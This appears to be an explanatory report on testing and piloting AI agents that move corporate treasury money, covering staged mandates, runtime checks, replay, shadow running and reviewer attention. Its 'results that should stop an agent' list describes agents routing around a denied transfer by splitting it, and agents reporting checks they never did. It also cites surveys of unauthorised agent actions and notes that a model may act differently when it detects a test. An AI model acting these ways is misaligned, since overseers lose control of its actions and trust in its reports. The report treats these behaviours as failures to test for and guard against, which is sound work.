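Dayos, a software company that supplied a case study for IMDA's framework, decides what its IT support agent may do based on whether an action can be reversed, how much harm an error would cause, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are low-risk and fully reversible, so the agent handles them alone and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%. In a treasury, reversibility depends on how much money the company can recover and how quickly it has to notice the mistake.

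A transfer between the company's own accounts is the easiest to undo, because the company controls both accounts and can usually send the money back the same day or the next. Transfers between subsidiaries need more care because they often create a loan from one legal entity to another, and the money may get stuck if the receiving subsidiary is in a country that restricts outgoing payments.

With a card payment, the payer can ask its bank to dispute the charge and reclaim the money through a chargeback. The payer often has about 120 days to request one. Chargebacks can cover fraud, missing goods or a wrong amount, but generally not an order that the agent should never have placed. The dispute may take weeks, and the merchant can contest it.

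An instant payment to an outsider leaves almost no time to react. The company's bank can ask for the money back, but an honest payee generally has to agree, and a fraudster has probably already moved it. An ordinary transfer dated for the next day is safer because the company can usually cancel it until the bank processes it. Delaying outside payments overnight therefore adds protection with little disruption when the due date allows it.

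A company generally cannot cancel a currency trade once the bank has confirmed it. It can make the opposite trade, but at the new exchange rate, and it pays the bank's margin on both trades. If the agent buys €1 million worth of dollars by mistake and the dollar falls by 1% before anyone notices, the company loses about €10,000 plus the two margins. If the dollar rises, the company may profit, but it should still record the trade as a mistake by the agent.

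Blockchain payments are the hardest to recover. Nobody can reverse a transaction once the network's computers have accepted it (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*). Issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens that track an ordinary currency, can sometimes freeze or confiscate funds, but the payer then depends on the issuer acting in time. Marino and Juels describe an agent that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have stopped the transfer, as long as the runtime check calculated the tokens' value itself rather than relying on the agent.

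When an agent's payments are hard to reverse, a company can compensate by narrowing another dimension of the agent's authority. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll, according to another of IMDA's case studies. Wages are hard to recover once paid, so the HR director authorises each monthly run separately and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Hardware outside the agent's control enforces these limits. The cap would stop the agent from paying everyone twice, but not from sending two employees' wages to each other's accounts.

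### The example company's ladder

The conditions and periods in this table are illustrative. Each entry condition applies in addition to the exit condition of the stage before it.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Entry condition | Exit condition | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Choose transfers and currency trades using past data | The company has 12 months of complete records | No choice breaks a limit or leaves an account short | 1 month |
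| 2. Shadow running | Make the same choices using live data, with no effect | Live balances from all 12 accounts reach the agent by 8 a.m. | The agent passes the replay test on live data, including a quarter-end, and escalates when balances are missing | 3 months |
| 3. Release by a person | Prepare transfers of up to €250,000 between own accounts; currency trades stay in shadow running | The runtime check blocks every forbidden test transfer | Reviewers override fewer than 2% of genuine proposals and catch at least nine in ten deliberately wrong ones | 3 months |
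| 4. Execution within tight limits | Transfer up to €250,000 at a time and €2 million a day between own accounts; recommend currency trades, which a dealer enters | A separate alarm for low balances works | The agent causes no missed payment, and staff can explain any transfer from the log | 90 days |
| 5. Execution within wider limits | Transfer up to €1 million at a time and €10 million a day between own accounts; make spot currency trades with three approved banks, within the same limits | The dealer has overridden fewer than 2% of recommended trades | No trade has the wrong currency, direction or amount | 6 months |
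| 6. Routine authority | Do the same as in stage 5, while people handle exceptions and check a monthly sample | Staff have completed a full day's work without the agent | The mandate ends after 12 months unless the company renews it | None |

For stage 4, the company has cut the daily limit from the €2.5 million in its original mandate to €2 million. This is only €200,000 above the usual day's total, so on busy days the last few transfers will go to the treasury manager. She will see how the agent behaves on those days, and the company can raise the limit later as a separate change.

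Stage 5 seems to break the rule about widening one dimension at a time, because it brings larger transfers, a new type of action and three new trading counterparties. To prepare, the company keeps currency trades one step behind transfers. The trades are spot trades, which exchange currency at today's rate and usually settle within two working days. The agent practises them in shadow running while people release its transfers, then recommends them to a dealer while it makes small transfers alone. Stage 5 then makes one change to each, raising the size of transfers and letting the agent execute trades itself. Both changes still begin on the same day, so if an account runs short of euros, the company may struggle to tell which one caused it. A more cautious company would raise the transfer limits first and permit the trades a few months later, as a separate stage.

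The exit condition for stage 3 includes deliberately wrong proposals because a low override rate can mean either that the agent's proposals are good or that reviewers are approving them without checking. IMDA warns of the second possibility and recommends also tracking how long reviewers take. If reviewers miss half of the planted errors, their approval of the genuine proposals is weak evidence that those proposals are sound.

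Explaining transfers from the log, as stage 4 requires, may be harder than it sounds. Callway and Grevy cite a 2026 survey in which AFP, an association of finance professionals, questioned 240 treasury practitioners who were piloting agents. Only 32% said without qualification that they could fully explain a specific recommendation under audit conditions.

After the minimum period, the agent moves to the next stage only if it has made enough transfers and the people responsible for approving the next mandate agree. At 30 transfers a day, stage 4 would produce about 1,900 transfers. Whether that is enough depends on how rare an error the company wants to rule out. If the approvers don't agree, the company can renew the current mandate or return the agent to an earlier stage.

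### Are stages arbitrary and slow?

The numbers are partly arbitrary. No theory determines whether stage 4 should last 90 days or 60, or whether €1 million is the right limit for stage 5. EY's roadmap runs for 18 months, while EY suggested a plan of 12 to 24 months in its 2025 survey of corporate treasuries in India. Such periods are planning conventions. But a limit can reduce losses even if it isn't ideal. If a fault goes unnoticed for five working days, it can affect €10 million under a limit of €2 million a day, or 5% of the example company's cash. Raising the limit to €10 million a day increases that to €50 million, or 25%.

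The objection about speed is stronger. The minimum periods add up to 16 months before routine authority, including seven before the agent makes any transfer alone. If staff spend five minutes on each of the 30 daily transfers, they will work about 370 hours over those seven months, at a cost of roughly €22,000 at €60 an hour. Sending a full day's transfers to the wrong accounts in stage 4 would cost only a few hundred euros in overnight interest, and the low-balance alarm covers the greater risk of missed wages. A company that will only ever use an agent for small transfers between its own accounts could reasonably shorten the earlier stages.

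The case for going slowly is much stronger for currency trades. If the agent traded the full €10 million limit in the wrong direction and the exchange rate moved 1% against the example company, the company would lose about €100,000. It could lose the whole amount of a payment to an outsider, so it leaves such payments out of this ladder. An agent would have to start again from replay before it could make them.

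AI companies often replace their models within months, and the example company's mandate lapses whenever the model changes. If every update sent the agent back to the start, it might never reach stage 6. The company can keep its test data and run a new version through replay in days, then shadow-run it for a short period. It then has to judge how much of the old version's record should count for the new one, and it should be stricter for currency trades than for transfers it can send back.

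A long stage can also give false confidence, because the agent may run for 90 days without meeting the situations that would make it fail. The exit conditions should therefore require the agent to get through specific events as well as a set period. Some events, such as a quarter-end, happen on schedule. The company can create others, for example by cutting off one bank's balances during shadow running to see whether the agent escalates or keeps using yesterday's figures.

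## Testing without real money

A company can find many of an agent's faults before the agent handles real money. In stage 1, the example company replays past days, simulates bad ones and feeds the agent false information. Shadow running needs live data, so it begins in stage 2.

### Replaying past days

A fair replay gives the agent only the information staff had at the time. Company ledgers make this difficult because staff correct them later. If a customer's payment arrived on Tuesday but the bank reported it on Wednesday, the ledger now shows Tuesday, and an agent using it would see the money a day early. The company therefore needs the bank's files as they first arrived, with their original timestamps. The model's training data may also include later information. If the data runs to early 2026, it may include 2025 exchange rates, so a replay of that year's currency trades would partly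 test the model's memory. The company should test currency trading on days after the training data ends.

The company then works through the year day by day. Receipts from customers and payments to suppliers stay as they were, since transfers between the company's own accounts rarely affect them. The account balances do change, so software recalculates them after each transfer the agent chooses and carries them into the next day.

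It is better to judge the agent by results, such as accounts that ran short, overdraft interest, idle cash and bank fees, than by whether it matches staff decisions. If staff left €900,000 in an account that pays no interest and the agent would have moved most of it to one that does, the agent's choice was better even though it differed from theirs. The company should also replay the year with a simple rule that tops up any account below its minimum, to find out whether the agent does better than the rule. It should run each difficult day several times, because a model can respond differently to the same data.

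Replay cannot show how a counterparty would have reacted. The records contain the rate a bank quoted for €200,000 at 10 a.m., but no rate for the €900,000 that the agent would have exchanged at noon. Such reactions matter more between banks, because a bank that holds back payments to save cash leaves other banks waiting for money, and they may hold back payments in turn. Aldasoro and Desai note that these delays can escalate into gridlock.

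### Simulating bad days

Last year's records may not contain a serious crisis, so the company has to invent one. Suppose the payroll account holds €1.4 million at 9 a.m., and a payroll of €2.2 million is due at noon. A €3 million customer payment is due in the collection account by 10 a.m., and the agent plans to move €800,000 of it to the payroll account. The tester delays that payment until 3 p.m.

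A good agent notices the problem soon after ten, finds another account with €800,000 to spare and escalates to the treasury manager, because the amount exceeds its €250,000 limit. The manager has 30 minutes to decide, so an escalation at 11.45 would probably come too late. The tester therefore has to score when the agent acted as well as what it chose.

This test can also expose a gap in the mandate. The mandate adds up only transfers between the same two accounts, so four transfers of €200,000 from four different accounts into one would all pass the runtime check. The wages would go out on time, but €800,000 would have moved without the review the treasurer expected. If she objects, the company can also limit the total the agent may move into any one account in a day.

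During a bank outage, balances may stop arriving, or yesterday's balances may keep arriving with no error message. An agent that handles the first case correctly may miss the second. If the bank carries out a €180,000 transfer but its confirmation never arrives, an agent that tries again may send the money twice. It should first check with the bank what happened to the original transfer.

To test a currency shock, the tester might simulate a 3% fall in the euro against the dollar within an hour, while one bank stops quoting and the others widen their margins. If the company must pay $1 million that day, and a euro was worth $1.16 before the fall, the dollars now cost about €27,000 more. The agent should still buy them, or escalate if it cannot get enough quotes, because waiting for the rate to recover would be speculating with the company's money.

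Simulated banks behave only as the tester has programmed them to, and nobody knows in advance which real banks would stop quoting prices, or for how long. The company also tests only the crises that somebody thought of. A model may also behave differently if it detects that a scenario is artificial.

### Experiments with a model as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai used invented scenarios to test whether a general-purpose model could manage a bank's cash. The scenarios took place in a high-value payment system, such as Fedwire in the US or Lynx in Canada, where banks settle large payments one by one in central bank money. To send payments, a bank can borrow from the central bank against collateral or wait for money from other banks. Throughout the day, a cash manager weighs the cost of borrowing against the delay to the bank's own payments.

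The economists used OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, with no extra training in payments. Newer models had replaced it by late 2026. The economists repeated the main scenarios on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and report consistent results. Each prompt told the model to pretend to be a cash manager, described the situation and asked what it would do.

| Test | Situation | Usual choice | Same choice in ten runs |
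|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may follow. | Delay both payments | 10 |
| Priorities | The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment next. | Send $1 and hold $2 | 9 |
| Funding | The bank must decide how much cash to obtain at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment is waiting, an urgent $10 payment is 90% likely, and the bank has a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of two periods. | Obtain $5 | 8 |

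In the first test, the economists gradually lowered the chance of the urgent payment. The model delayed both small payments in all ten runs at every chance down to 0.5%, and in seven of ten at 0.1%. Raising the amounts, even to billions of dollars, made no difference. Aldasoro and Desai see a clear precautionary motive in this. But at 0.5%, waiting makes sense only if delaying the urgent payment costs more than 200 times as much as delaying the two small ones. The prompt gave no costs, so the model could not have calculated whether waiting was worthwhile. Its consistent answers may reflect good judgment or just a general tendency toward caution.

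The second test shows more clearly that a consistent answer can be a poor one. If the expected $2 doesn't arrive, the bank can't cover the urgent payment whether it sends $1 (leaving $9) or $2 (leaving $8). If the $2 does arrive, the bank has enough either way. Sending the $2 payment would therefore have settled more at the same 5% risk of falling short. The economists acknowledge that the model's choice was not fully optimal. In the one run that differed, the model delayed both payments, which removed the risk.

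They also lowered the chance of receiving the $2 to as little as 10%, and report that the model still made its usual choice. Sending $1 would then leave a 45% chance of being unable to make the urgent payment. In the first test, the same model had refused to send $1 payments when the chance of an urgent payment was only 1%. Together, these results would give a treasurer reason to doubt that the model was weighing the risks at all.

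In the third test, the model chose well. Obtaining $5 costs 7.5 cents and obtaining $10 costs 15 cents, while the risk of running short with $5 adds less than a cent on average, even if late borrowing costs 5%. However, the published summary of the model's reasoning mistakenly gives the chance of having to borrow as 0.045%, as if both incoming payments had to fail. One failure is enough to leave the bank short, so the chance is about 1.8%, or 40 times higher. The mistake did not change the best choice here, but it could if running short cost much more.

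Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode, running on GPT-5, answer multiple-choice questions in an online form. In one, a client who usually transferred $1 million to $5 million suddenly requested several transfers of $50 million. The agent completed the form without help and tended to refer suspicious cases to a person. But the form listed verifying and flagging among the possible answers, and an agent at work has to detect problems without such prompts.

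The economists describe their work as a first step. They tested one agent that considered only its own bank's costs, in simple situations without the rules of any particular payment system. They expect such agents to do worse in unprecedented events, and in their SUERF summary they call for simulations with many agents before any system-wide deployment. In the working paper, they suggest that routine cash management could be automated, but in the abstract of the journal version, Aldasoro and Desai ask whether models can assist with it, a more modest framing that fits the evidence better.

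### False and manipulated inputs

The online form gave the agent true information about an odd request. A tester can also falsify the information, for example by adding a zero to a wage file, changing the account number on an invoice or forging an email about new bank details. An altered wage file can mislead even an agent that can only move money between the company's own accounts, while an altered invoice matters only once the agent may pay outsiders.

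The test set needs plenty of genuine documents, because an agent that rejects everything would catch every forgery. Suppose an agent escalates 18 of 20 altered documents but also 40 of 100 genuine ones. The treasury manager would receive 58 escalations, more than two-thirds of them false alarms, and might soon start approving them without reading them.

For each altered document, the tester should record what the agent proposed and what the runtime check did. If the agent accepts a forged email and the check denies the transfer, only the check prevented a loss. Relying on the check alone may be acceptable when it permits transfers only to a list of 12 accounts. It is much less acceptable for payments to suppliers, whose details often change for legitimate reasons.

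Agents can also overstep when nobody is trying to deceive them. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *JP Morgan* (2026), an article in the Greek business press, cites a survey by the software company AvePoint in which 34.1% of companies that reported security incidents involving agents had experienced unauthorised actions, including transactions and data changes. The survey was not specifically about corporate payments, and AvePoint sells data security products. Even so, testers should include ordinary days with no attempted deception and look for actions that nobody requested.

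These tests miss kinds of attack that no one has invented yet. A fixed set of forgeries also stops being useful once developers have seen it, because they can adjust the agent to pass. People outside the project should therefore write new cases for each round, and the company should not treat a perfect score as proof that the agent is safe from fraud.

### JPMorgan and Hyundai Card's simulated trades

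In November 2026, JPMorgan and Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, announced a test in which a corporate client's agent exchanged currency through a bank's agent, without real money. The Indian newspaper Business Standard, drawing on CNBC and Hyundai Card's announcement, describes simulated trades between hypothetical foreign subsidiaries on Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain platform. The amounts below are less certain than the design, because they come from the Argentine business site iProUP and do not appear in Business Standard's account.

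1. The Frankfurt subsidiary had to keep at least €4.5 million in its euro account. If the balance fell below that, Hyundai Card's agent had to top it up using pounds from the London subsidiary.
2. The agent checked both subsidiaries' balances and requested quotes from three banks. The Kinexys agent supplied one quote, and the other two banks were simulated.
3. The agent chose the best quote and could buy up to €800,000.
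4. The Kinexys agent verified the other agent's identity and its authority to make the trade.
5. Trades within the limits went ahead automatically. The system rejected requests outside them or referred them to a person.

In the demonstration, the system blocked a trade that would have taken the sterling account below its own minimum. The example company's mandate similarly protects paying accounts.

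The checks run in software that JPMorgan calls the Kinexys Agentic Layer. According to iProUP, the software verifies an agent's identity, delegated authority and intent before an instruction reaches the payment system. 葉 (2026) reports in *摩根大通攜手現代卡 首度完成區塊鏈AI資金管理測試* that an agent may draft its own permissions, but the company's staff have to approve them. Having the agent draft them saves work, but staff may accept more generous limits than they would have written themselves.

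The test is better evidence about these controls than about the agent's judgment, because a fixed rule could top up an account when it falls below €4.5 million and take the cheapest of three quotes. The harder problem was letting one institution's software accept an instruction from another's. Even that was easier than it would be in real use, because Kinexys built both sides' agents and the checks between them. JPMorgan still blocks outside AI agents from consumers' accounts, as its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed in October 2026. Neither Business Standard nor iProUP reports how many trades the agents attempted or how often they made mistakes. The blocked trade shows that the control worked at least once, but a treasurer would want to know how it performed against many different attempts to get around it.

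Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told CNBC that accountability and the risks of trading without direct human oversight were bigger hurdles than the technology. He gave the example of an agent with authority to trade up to $5 million. The system would reject any larger request. "The agent will never be able to do anything out of the box," he said, according to CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*. But an agent can still lose money within its limit. If it accepts a rate 1% worse than the market on a $5 million trade, the company loses $50,000. Ollie Harris, the global head of Kinexys, warns in iProUP's report that agents can make wrong decisions without recognising them.

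Price will matter more in the next phase, in the first half of 2027, when the companies plan to test several agents that negotiate, reach agreements and pay one another. An agent that picks from three quotes can at worst choose the most expensive one, but an agent that negotiates can agree to a price that no bank had offered. Its mandate would need to limit how far a price may differ from an independent market rate. Testers would also have to find out whether errors spread between agents. AvePoint's chief executive, Tianyi Jiang, warns in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that one faulty agent could feed wrong data to others and set off a rapid series of mistaken transfers.

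Testing with other banks will be harder still. According to 葉, JPMorgan's research report, published after the trial, concludes that payments by agents across banks require a common trust framework, including digital identity, rules for delegating authority and tamper-resistant records. JPMorgan has not announced a date for a commercial product.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent works with the company's real accounts, deadlines and interruptions instead of invented data. This tests whether it can handle files in the wrong format and reach a decision before the bank's deadline. The company can also see how often the agent would have escalated, and so how many people it would need to handle those cases.

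Comparing the agent with staff can easily mislead if the agent sees the accounts after staff have acted. Suppose a treasury analyst tops up the supplier account at 9.20 and the agent checks it at 9.25. The agent finds enough money there and does nothing, which looks like agreement but doesn't test its judgment. To avoid this, the company can give both the same balances at 9.00 and record the agent's decision before anyone moves money. Staff shouldn't see that decision, because they might copy it.

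When the agent and staff reach different decisions, someone who made neither decision should compare them, ideally without knowing which was the agent's. The reviewer may find that staff knew something the agent didn't, such as that a customer had called to say it planned to pay early. The company must then either add that kind of information to the agent's data or treat it as a reason to keep human review.

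Shadow running still cannot show what the agent's transfers would have done. Because no transfer is sent, the bank never rejects one and no subsidiary is left short of cash. For currency trades, the agent can record a quoted rate, but without a trade nobody knows whether the bank would have honoured it. Banks may also become reluctant to quote to a customer that never trades. Fraudsters have little reason to attack an agent that cannot pay anyone, so three months without fraud provide almost no evidence that the agent can resist it.

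### Results that should stop an agent

An average score can hide a failure that would be disastrous with real money. If an agent handles 99% of cases well but sends money twice whenever a confirmation goes missing, the company shouldn't proceed on the strength of the 99%. The following results should keep the agent away from real money until the company has found and fixed the cause:

- The runtime check lets through a transfer that the mandate forbids. This fault lies outside the agent, and replacing the model will not fix it.
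- After a denial, the agent looks for another way to make the same transfer, for example by splitting it or using a different account.
- The agent treats missing or outdated balances as current instead of escalating.
- The agent reports a check that it did not carry out, such as confirming a balance it never requested. Reviewers could no longer rely on its explanations.
- Given the same facts, the agent sometimes makes a safe choice and sometimes one that leaves an important payment unfunded.
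- The agent escalates so often, or so late, that staff cannot make a proper decision.

Deciding whether to continue takes more judgment when a forged document deceives the agent. No known training method makes a model immune to such deception, so a company that demanded a perfect record would never use an agent. The company may reasonably continue if the check reliably blocks the resulting transfers and the agent can move money only between the company's own accounts. An agent that will pay outsiders should not advance while a forged document can get a payment past both the agent and the check.

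If a simple rule performs as well as the agent in replay and under stress, the company should use the rule.

After fixing a fault, developers often rerun the test that exposed it. A pass may show only that they have taught the agent that case. The company should keep some cases hidden from the developers and use them to test whether the agent can handle the same problem with different accounts, amounts and wording.

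## Running a pilot with real money

In stage 3 of the example company's ladder, the agent's proposals move real money for the first time, but a person still releases each transfer. The company has to choose a task for the agent, keep running the old process for comparison, and find out whether the people releasing the transfers really check them.

### Choosing the first task

A good first task comes up often, involves small amounts, is easy to undo and has a right answer that staff can recognise soon afterwards. The example company's 30 small daily transfers between its own accounts meet all four conditions. The transfers give the company about 600 proposals to study in four weeks. A misdirected transfer usually costs a little overnight interest. Within two working days, staff can see whether each account covered its payments and how much cash sat idle.

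Other treasury tasks fail at least one condition. A monthly payroll run would happen only three times in a three-month pilot. Supplier payments are frequent, but a fraudster who receives one won't return the money. Currency hedges have no clear right answer, because whether a hedge makes or loses money doesn't show whether it was sensible. After three months, nobody could be sure how well the agent had done.

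Banks sometimes choose the pilot task by value instead. *Sibos 2025*, in Technology Record, a magazine that Microsoft supports, quotes a panellist at that year's Sibos banking conference. He advised starting with a simple use case but ranked money first among his criteria. That ranking suits an agent that writes reports, one of his examples, but when an agent moves cash, the most valuable task is often also the one where a mistake costs most.

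### Keeping the old process running

During shadow running, staff and the agent can both decide on every transfer. Once the pilot uses real money, the company has to make sure only one of them sends each transfer, or it may move the money twice.

The example company could compare the agent's proposals with an analyst's on a sample of accounts. Each morning, software picks three of the 12 accounts at random. As in shadow running, an analyst works out what those accounts need without seeing the agent's proposals. The agent's proposals then go to a different person for release, and the company later compares both sets of answers with what the accounts turned out to need. The accounts have to be chosen at random because an analyst who picks them herself may avoid the awkward ones on busy days.

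The old process is also the backup. If the agent has proposed nothing by 10 a.m., staff prepare the day's transfers themselves, which leaves them time before the banks' deadlines. Doing so also keeps them in practice in case the company has to suspend the agent.

The runtime check already logs each proposal with its evidence, the rules applied and the outcome. To judge the agent and its reviewers, the company should also record:

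- when each balance and forecast that the agent used arrived
- the version of the model, its instructions and its tools
- who reviewed the proposal, when they opened it and when they decided
- what they changed, and why
- what the bank carried out, matched against what the reviewer approved
- any shortfall, idle cash or fee that followed
- transfers that the agent should have proposed but didn't
- any help the agent received, such as an engineer repairing a file

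An agent that negotiates also needs a record of its conversations. PYMNTS reports that BNY's system for negotiating agents stores the messages they exchange, along with the control checks and human decisions. A treasurer could use the messages to check, for instance, whether her agent had revealed the highest price it would pay.

### What institutions have tried

BNY, a large US bank, and Microsoft announced the best-known case in November 2026. Their agents negotiated the price of a US Treasury bill, which is short-term government debt. According to *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, Microsoft's treasury told its agent which terms it would accept. The agents then bargained through BNY's software, which let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way. People approved the trade after the agents agreed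 on a price.

The Business Times calls the trade a proof of concept and doesn't report how large it was, what price the agents reached or whether it settled, meaning that the security and the cash changed hands. It is therefore safest to treat the trade as agreed and approved, but not as confirmation that money moved.

A Treasury bill was a sensible choice because its market price is easy to look up, so a bad deal would stand out. But companies can already buy these bills electronically at quoted prices, so a useful test would compare the negotiated price with those quotes. Bloomberg's journalists reviewed a transcript and remarked on how polite the agents were, but that doesn't show whether the price was good. BNY plans to extend the system to currency payments, collateral terms and repo deals, which are short-term loans secured by securities. Some of these have no public price, so a poor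 result would be harder to spot.

In March 2026, Santander and Mastercard announced a payment that an AI agent had started. Computer Weekly's *Santander and Mastercard complete test of AI-initiated payment* reports that Santander processed it through its own systems in real-life conditions, though in a controlled environment, so money apparently moved. The system lets an agent initiate and complete payments within preset limits and permissions. The article doesn't identify anyone who approved this payment, and it gives neither the amount nor any measure of errors. A single successful payment shows little beyond the fact that the connection works.

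Mastercard has since run similar tests with Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore. In one, an agent bought a cup of coffee under instructions the customer had given in advance, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. In the other, a pilot in Singapore, an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business. Here a person approved the terms of a purchase beforehand but not the purchase itself, which is closer to the example company's stage 4 than to stage 3. A company copying this arrangement would need to know how often an agent buys the wrong thing within its limits, which The Paypers does not report.

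The digital asset bank Sygnum gives more detail about a test it announced in May 2026, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude turned plain-text instructions into a series of transactions on a live blockchain. According to Sygnum (2026), the agent planned each step, reviewed the programs it would interact with and flagged risks. The user then signed each transaction with a key that never left the user's device. The funds were real and belonged to the individual taking part. The announcement refers to a client signing every action, but according to its notes, the pilot used no client data, wallets or funds. Sygnum had not made the agent available to clients, and its statement does not give the number of transactions or errors.

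Having the user sign each transaction is a strong control, because an agent without the key cannot send anything by itself. It suits blockchain payments, which nobody can reverse. But if the user relies on the agent to explain what a transaction will do, a wrong explanation may lead the user to sign the wrong transaction.

By June 2025, BNY was also using agents in its daily operations to validate payment instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal. Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails* adds that these agents have their own logins and direct managers, and that each works in a narrow team to limit the information it sees. Another BNY agent, which repairs computer code, asks a human manager for approval. Neither article describes such a step for the payment agents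 or states whether a payment can go out on an agent's validation alone. To judge this work, a bank would need to know how often the agent passes a faulty instruction and how often it holds up a good one. Neither article reports these error rates.

The paper on SAFR, the Singaporean design for runtime checks, includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore, according to Fintech News Singapore. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) relays the Monetary Authority of Singapore's statement that industry members have applied the framework to payments and treasury operations, where agents "can execute routine transactions within predefined mandates". This describes what the agents can do, but neither summary reports whether money moved in these cases, who approved the transactions,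 or how often the agents were wrong.

None of these accounts includes an error rate that a treasurer could compare with her own agent's. Institutions also choose which pilots to announce, and a bank that stopped a trial after a bad transfer would have little reason to publicize it.

### How approval becomes a formality

In most of these cases, a person approved something, but approval gives little protection if the reviewer isn't paying attention. Suppose the example company's agent makes one mistake in every 500 proposals. At 30 proposals a day, a reviewer who sees them all encounters a mistake about once every 17 working days. In between, she approves hundreds of correct transfers, and each one gives her more reason to expect the next to be correct. Psychologists have observed this tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too readily, known as automation bias, in pilots and doctors who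 followed wrong advice.

The design of the approval screen can make this worse. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation, a busy reviewer will lean towards approving. A reviewer who sees the agent's amount first may look for reasons it is right instead of working out the amount herself. And if she sees only the data the agent used, she can't discover that a balance is out of date.

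A company can help reviewers stay attentive by showing them balances taken directly from the bank, asking for a short reason for rejections and some approvals, and limiting how many proposals one person reviews in a sitting. None of these measures guarantees attention. Payment reviewers may also behave differently from aircraft pilots or doctors, so the company has to test its own staff.

### Planting errors

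The most direct test is to slip deliberately wrong proposals in among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, they miss one in five. If the agent itself errs once in 500 proposals, then about one error in 2,500 proposals gets through:

1/500 × 1/5 = 1/2,500

For the example company, that is one bad transfer about every 83 working days, or roughly four months. That rate may be tolerable for €60,000 transfers between its own accounts. But catching 40 out of 50 would fail the company's exit condition for stage 3, which requires reviewers to catch at least nine in ten.

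The same result helps to estimate how often the agent errs. Suppose reviewers find four genuine mistakes in 2,500 proposals, or one in 625. If they catch 80% of mistakes, the agent probably made about five, or one in 500. An estimate based on so few mistakes is uncertain, so the company should also check a sample of approved transfers against what happened to the accounts afterwards.

The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's own. Suppose 30 of the 50 were obvious duplicates of earlier transfers, and reviewers caught them all. The other 20 relied on yesterday's balances, and reviewers caught ten. Reviewers still caught 40 of the 50 overall. But if the agent's real mistakes all come from outdated balances, half of them will get through, which is one error per 1,000 proposals. The company should therefore report results separately for each kind of error,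 and base new planted errors on mistakes the agent made in replay and shadow running.

Planted errors also have to pass the runtime check, or the reviewer will never see them. A transfer to an unlisted account would be blocked. Better examples are a transfer in the wrong direction, a second top-up to the same account, or a transfer that would leave an account short three days later.

The company must make sure that a planted transfer cannot reach the bank even if a reviewer approves it. The risk function can keep a list of planted proposals, hidden from reviewers, and the payment software can block anything on that list. The company should test this block before planting the first error. If a reviewer approves a planted transfer, the software alerts her immediately so that she can learn from the mistake and doesn't record the transfer as made.

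Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when. This will probably make them more careful, but the catch rate measured during the pilot may not hold if the planting stops afterward. The company also has to count how many genuine proposals reviewers wrongly reject. Otherwise, a reviewer who fears punishment for a missed error could score perfectly by rejecting anything unusual.

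### Reading the override rate

The override rate often falls during a pilot, and planted errors help show whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking its work. The invented figures below assume that every override was correct and that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones.

| | Month 1 | Month 3, attentive reviewers | Month 3, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
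| Genuine proposals | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Overridden | 36 (6%) | 9 (1.5%) | 9 (1.5%) |
| Planted errors caught | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Estimated real errors by the agent | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Estimated real errors approved | 4 | 1 | 11 |

In both versions of month 3, the override rate meets the example company's target of under 2%. With inattentive reviewers, the agent makes half as many mistakes as in month 1, but almost three times as many get through. Somebody who looked only at the override rate would think the pilot was going very well.

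The override rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to errors. Early in a pilot, a reviewer may change €60,000 to €70,000 because she has always kept a little more in that account. After a few weeks she may stop bothering, and the rate falls even though the agent is the same and she is checking just as carefully. Recording a reason for each override lets the company separate mistakes from preferences. The company should also look at what happened after each override, because sometimes the agent was right and the reviewer was wrong.

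Review time, which IMDA recommends tracking, is ambiguous too. If the typical review drops from 70 seconds to eight, the reviewer may have become faster with practice or may be clicking without reading. If she still catches the same share of errors, practice is the better explanation.

### How a pilot can mislead

Even with careful reviewers, a pilot may look better than the full deployment that follows, partly because the project team often picks the easy cases. Suppose the example company leaves out the two subsidiaries whose customers pay irregularly, because their data is messy. The agent then performs well on ten accounts, and the company extends it to all 12 based on that record. The company should list the accounts it left out and why, and treat them as untested.

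Extra staff can hide problems as well. During a pilot, an engineer may notice at 7.30 that a bank's balance file hasn't arrived and fix it before the agent starts work. A year later, that engineer will be on another project. The company should count such fixes as prevented failures, and run the last few weeks of the pilot with only the staff it expects to keep.

A pilot in calm conditions gives little information about a crisis. newmoney's *Οι AI agments μπαίνουν στα dealing rooms*, a Greek report on agents in bond trading, notes that automated trading systems proved inadequate during past market turmoil. In the same report, Michael Roberts, HSBC's head of corporate and institutional banking, expects that agents could trade bonds at Wall Street banks within two years, but that experienced staff will have to stay involved to prevent uncontrolled behaviour. If customers paid on time and no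 bank had an outage during the example company's pilot, the company still has to rely on its simulated crises for evidence of how the agent behaves under stress.

Pilot results can also go out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in FX Markets*, Barnett and Cho (2026), who run currency trading and engineering for markets at BNY, observe that traditional controls on trading algorithms assume fairly stable logic, which a bank can document and approve at one point in time. They consider these controls usable but not yet specific enough for systems that adapt. If an agent uses notes from earlier days in later decisions, its behaviour can change gradually during a pilot even though the model stays the same. The company should compare the agent's results from the first and last months before combining them into one error rate.

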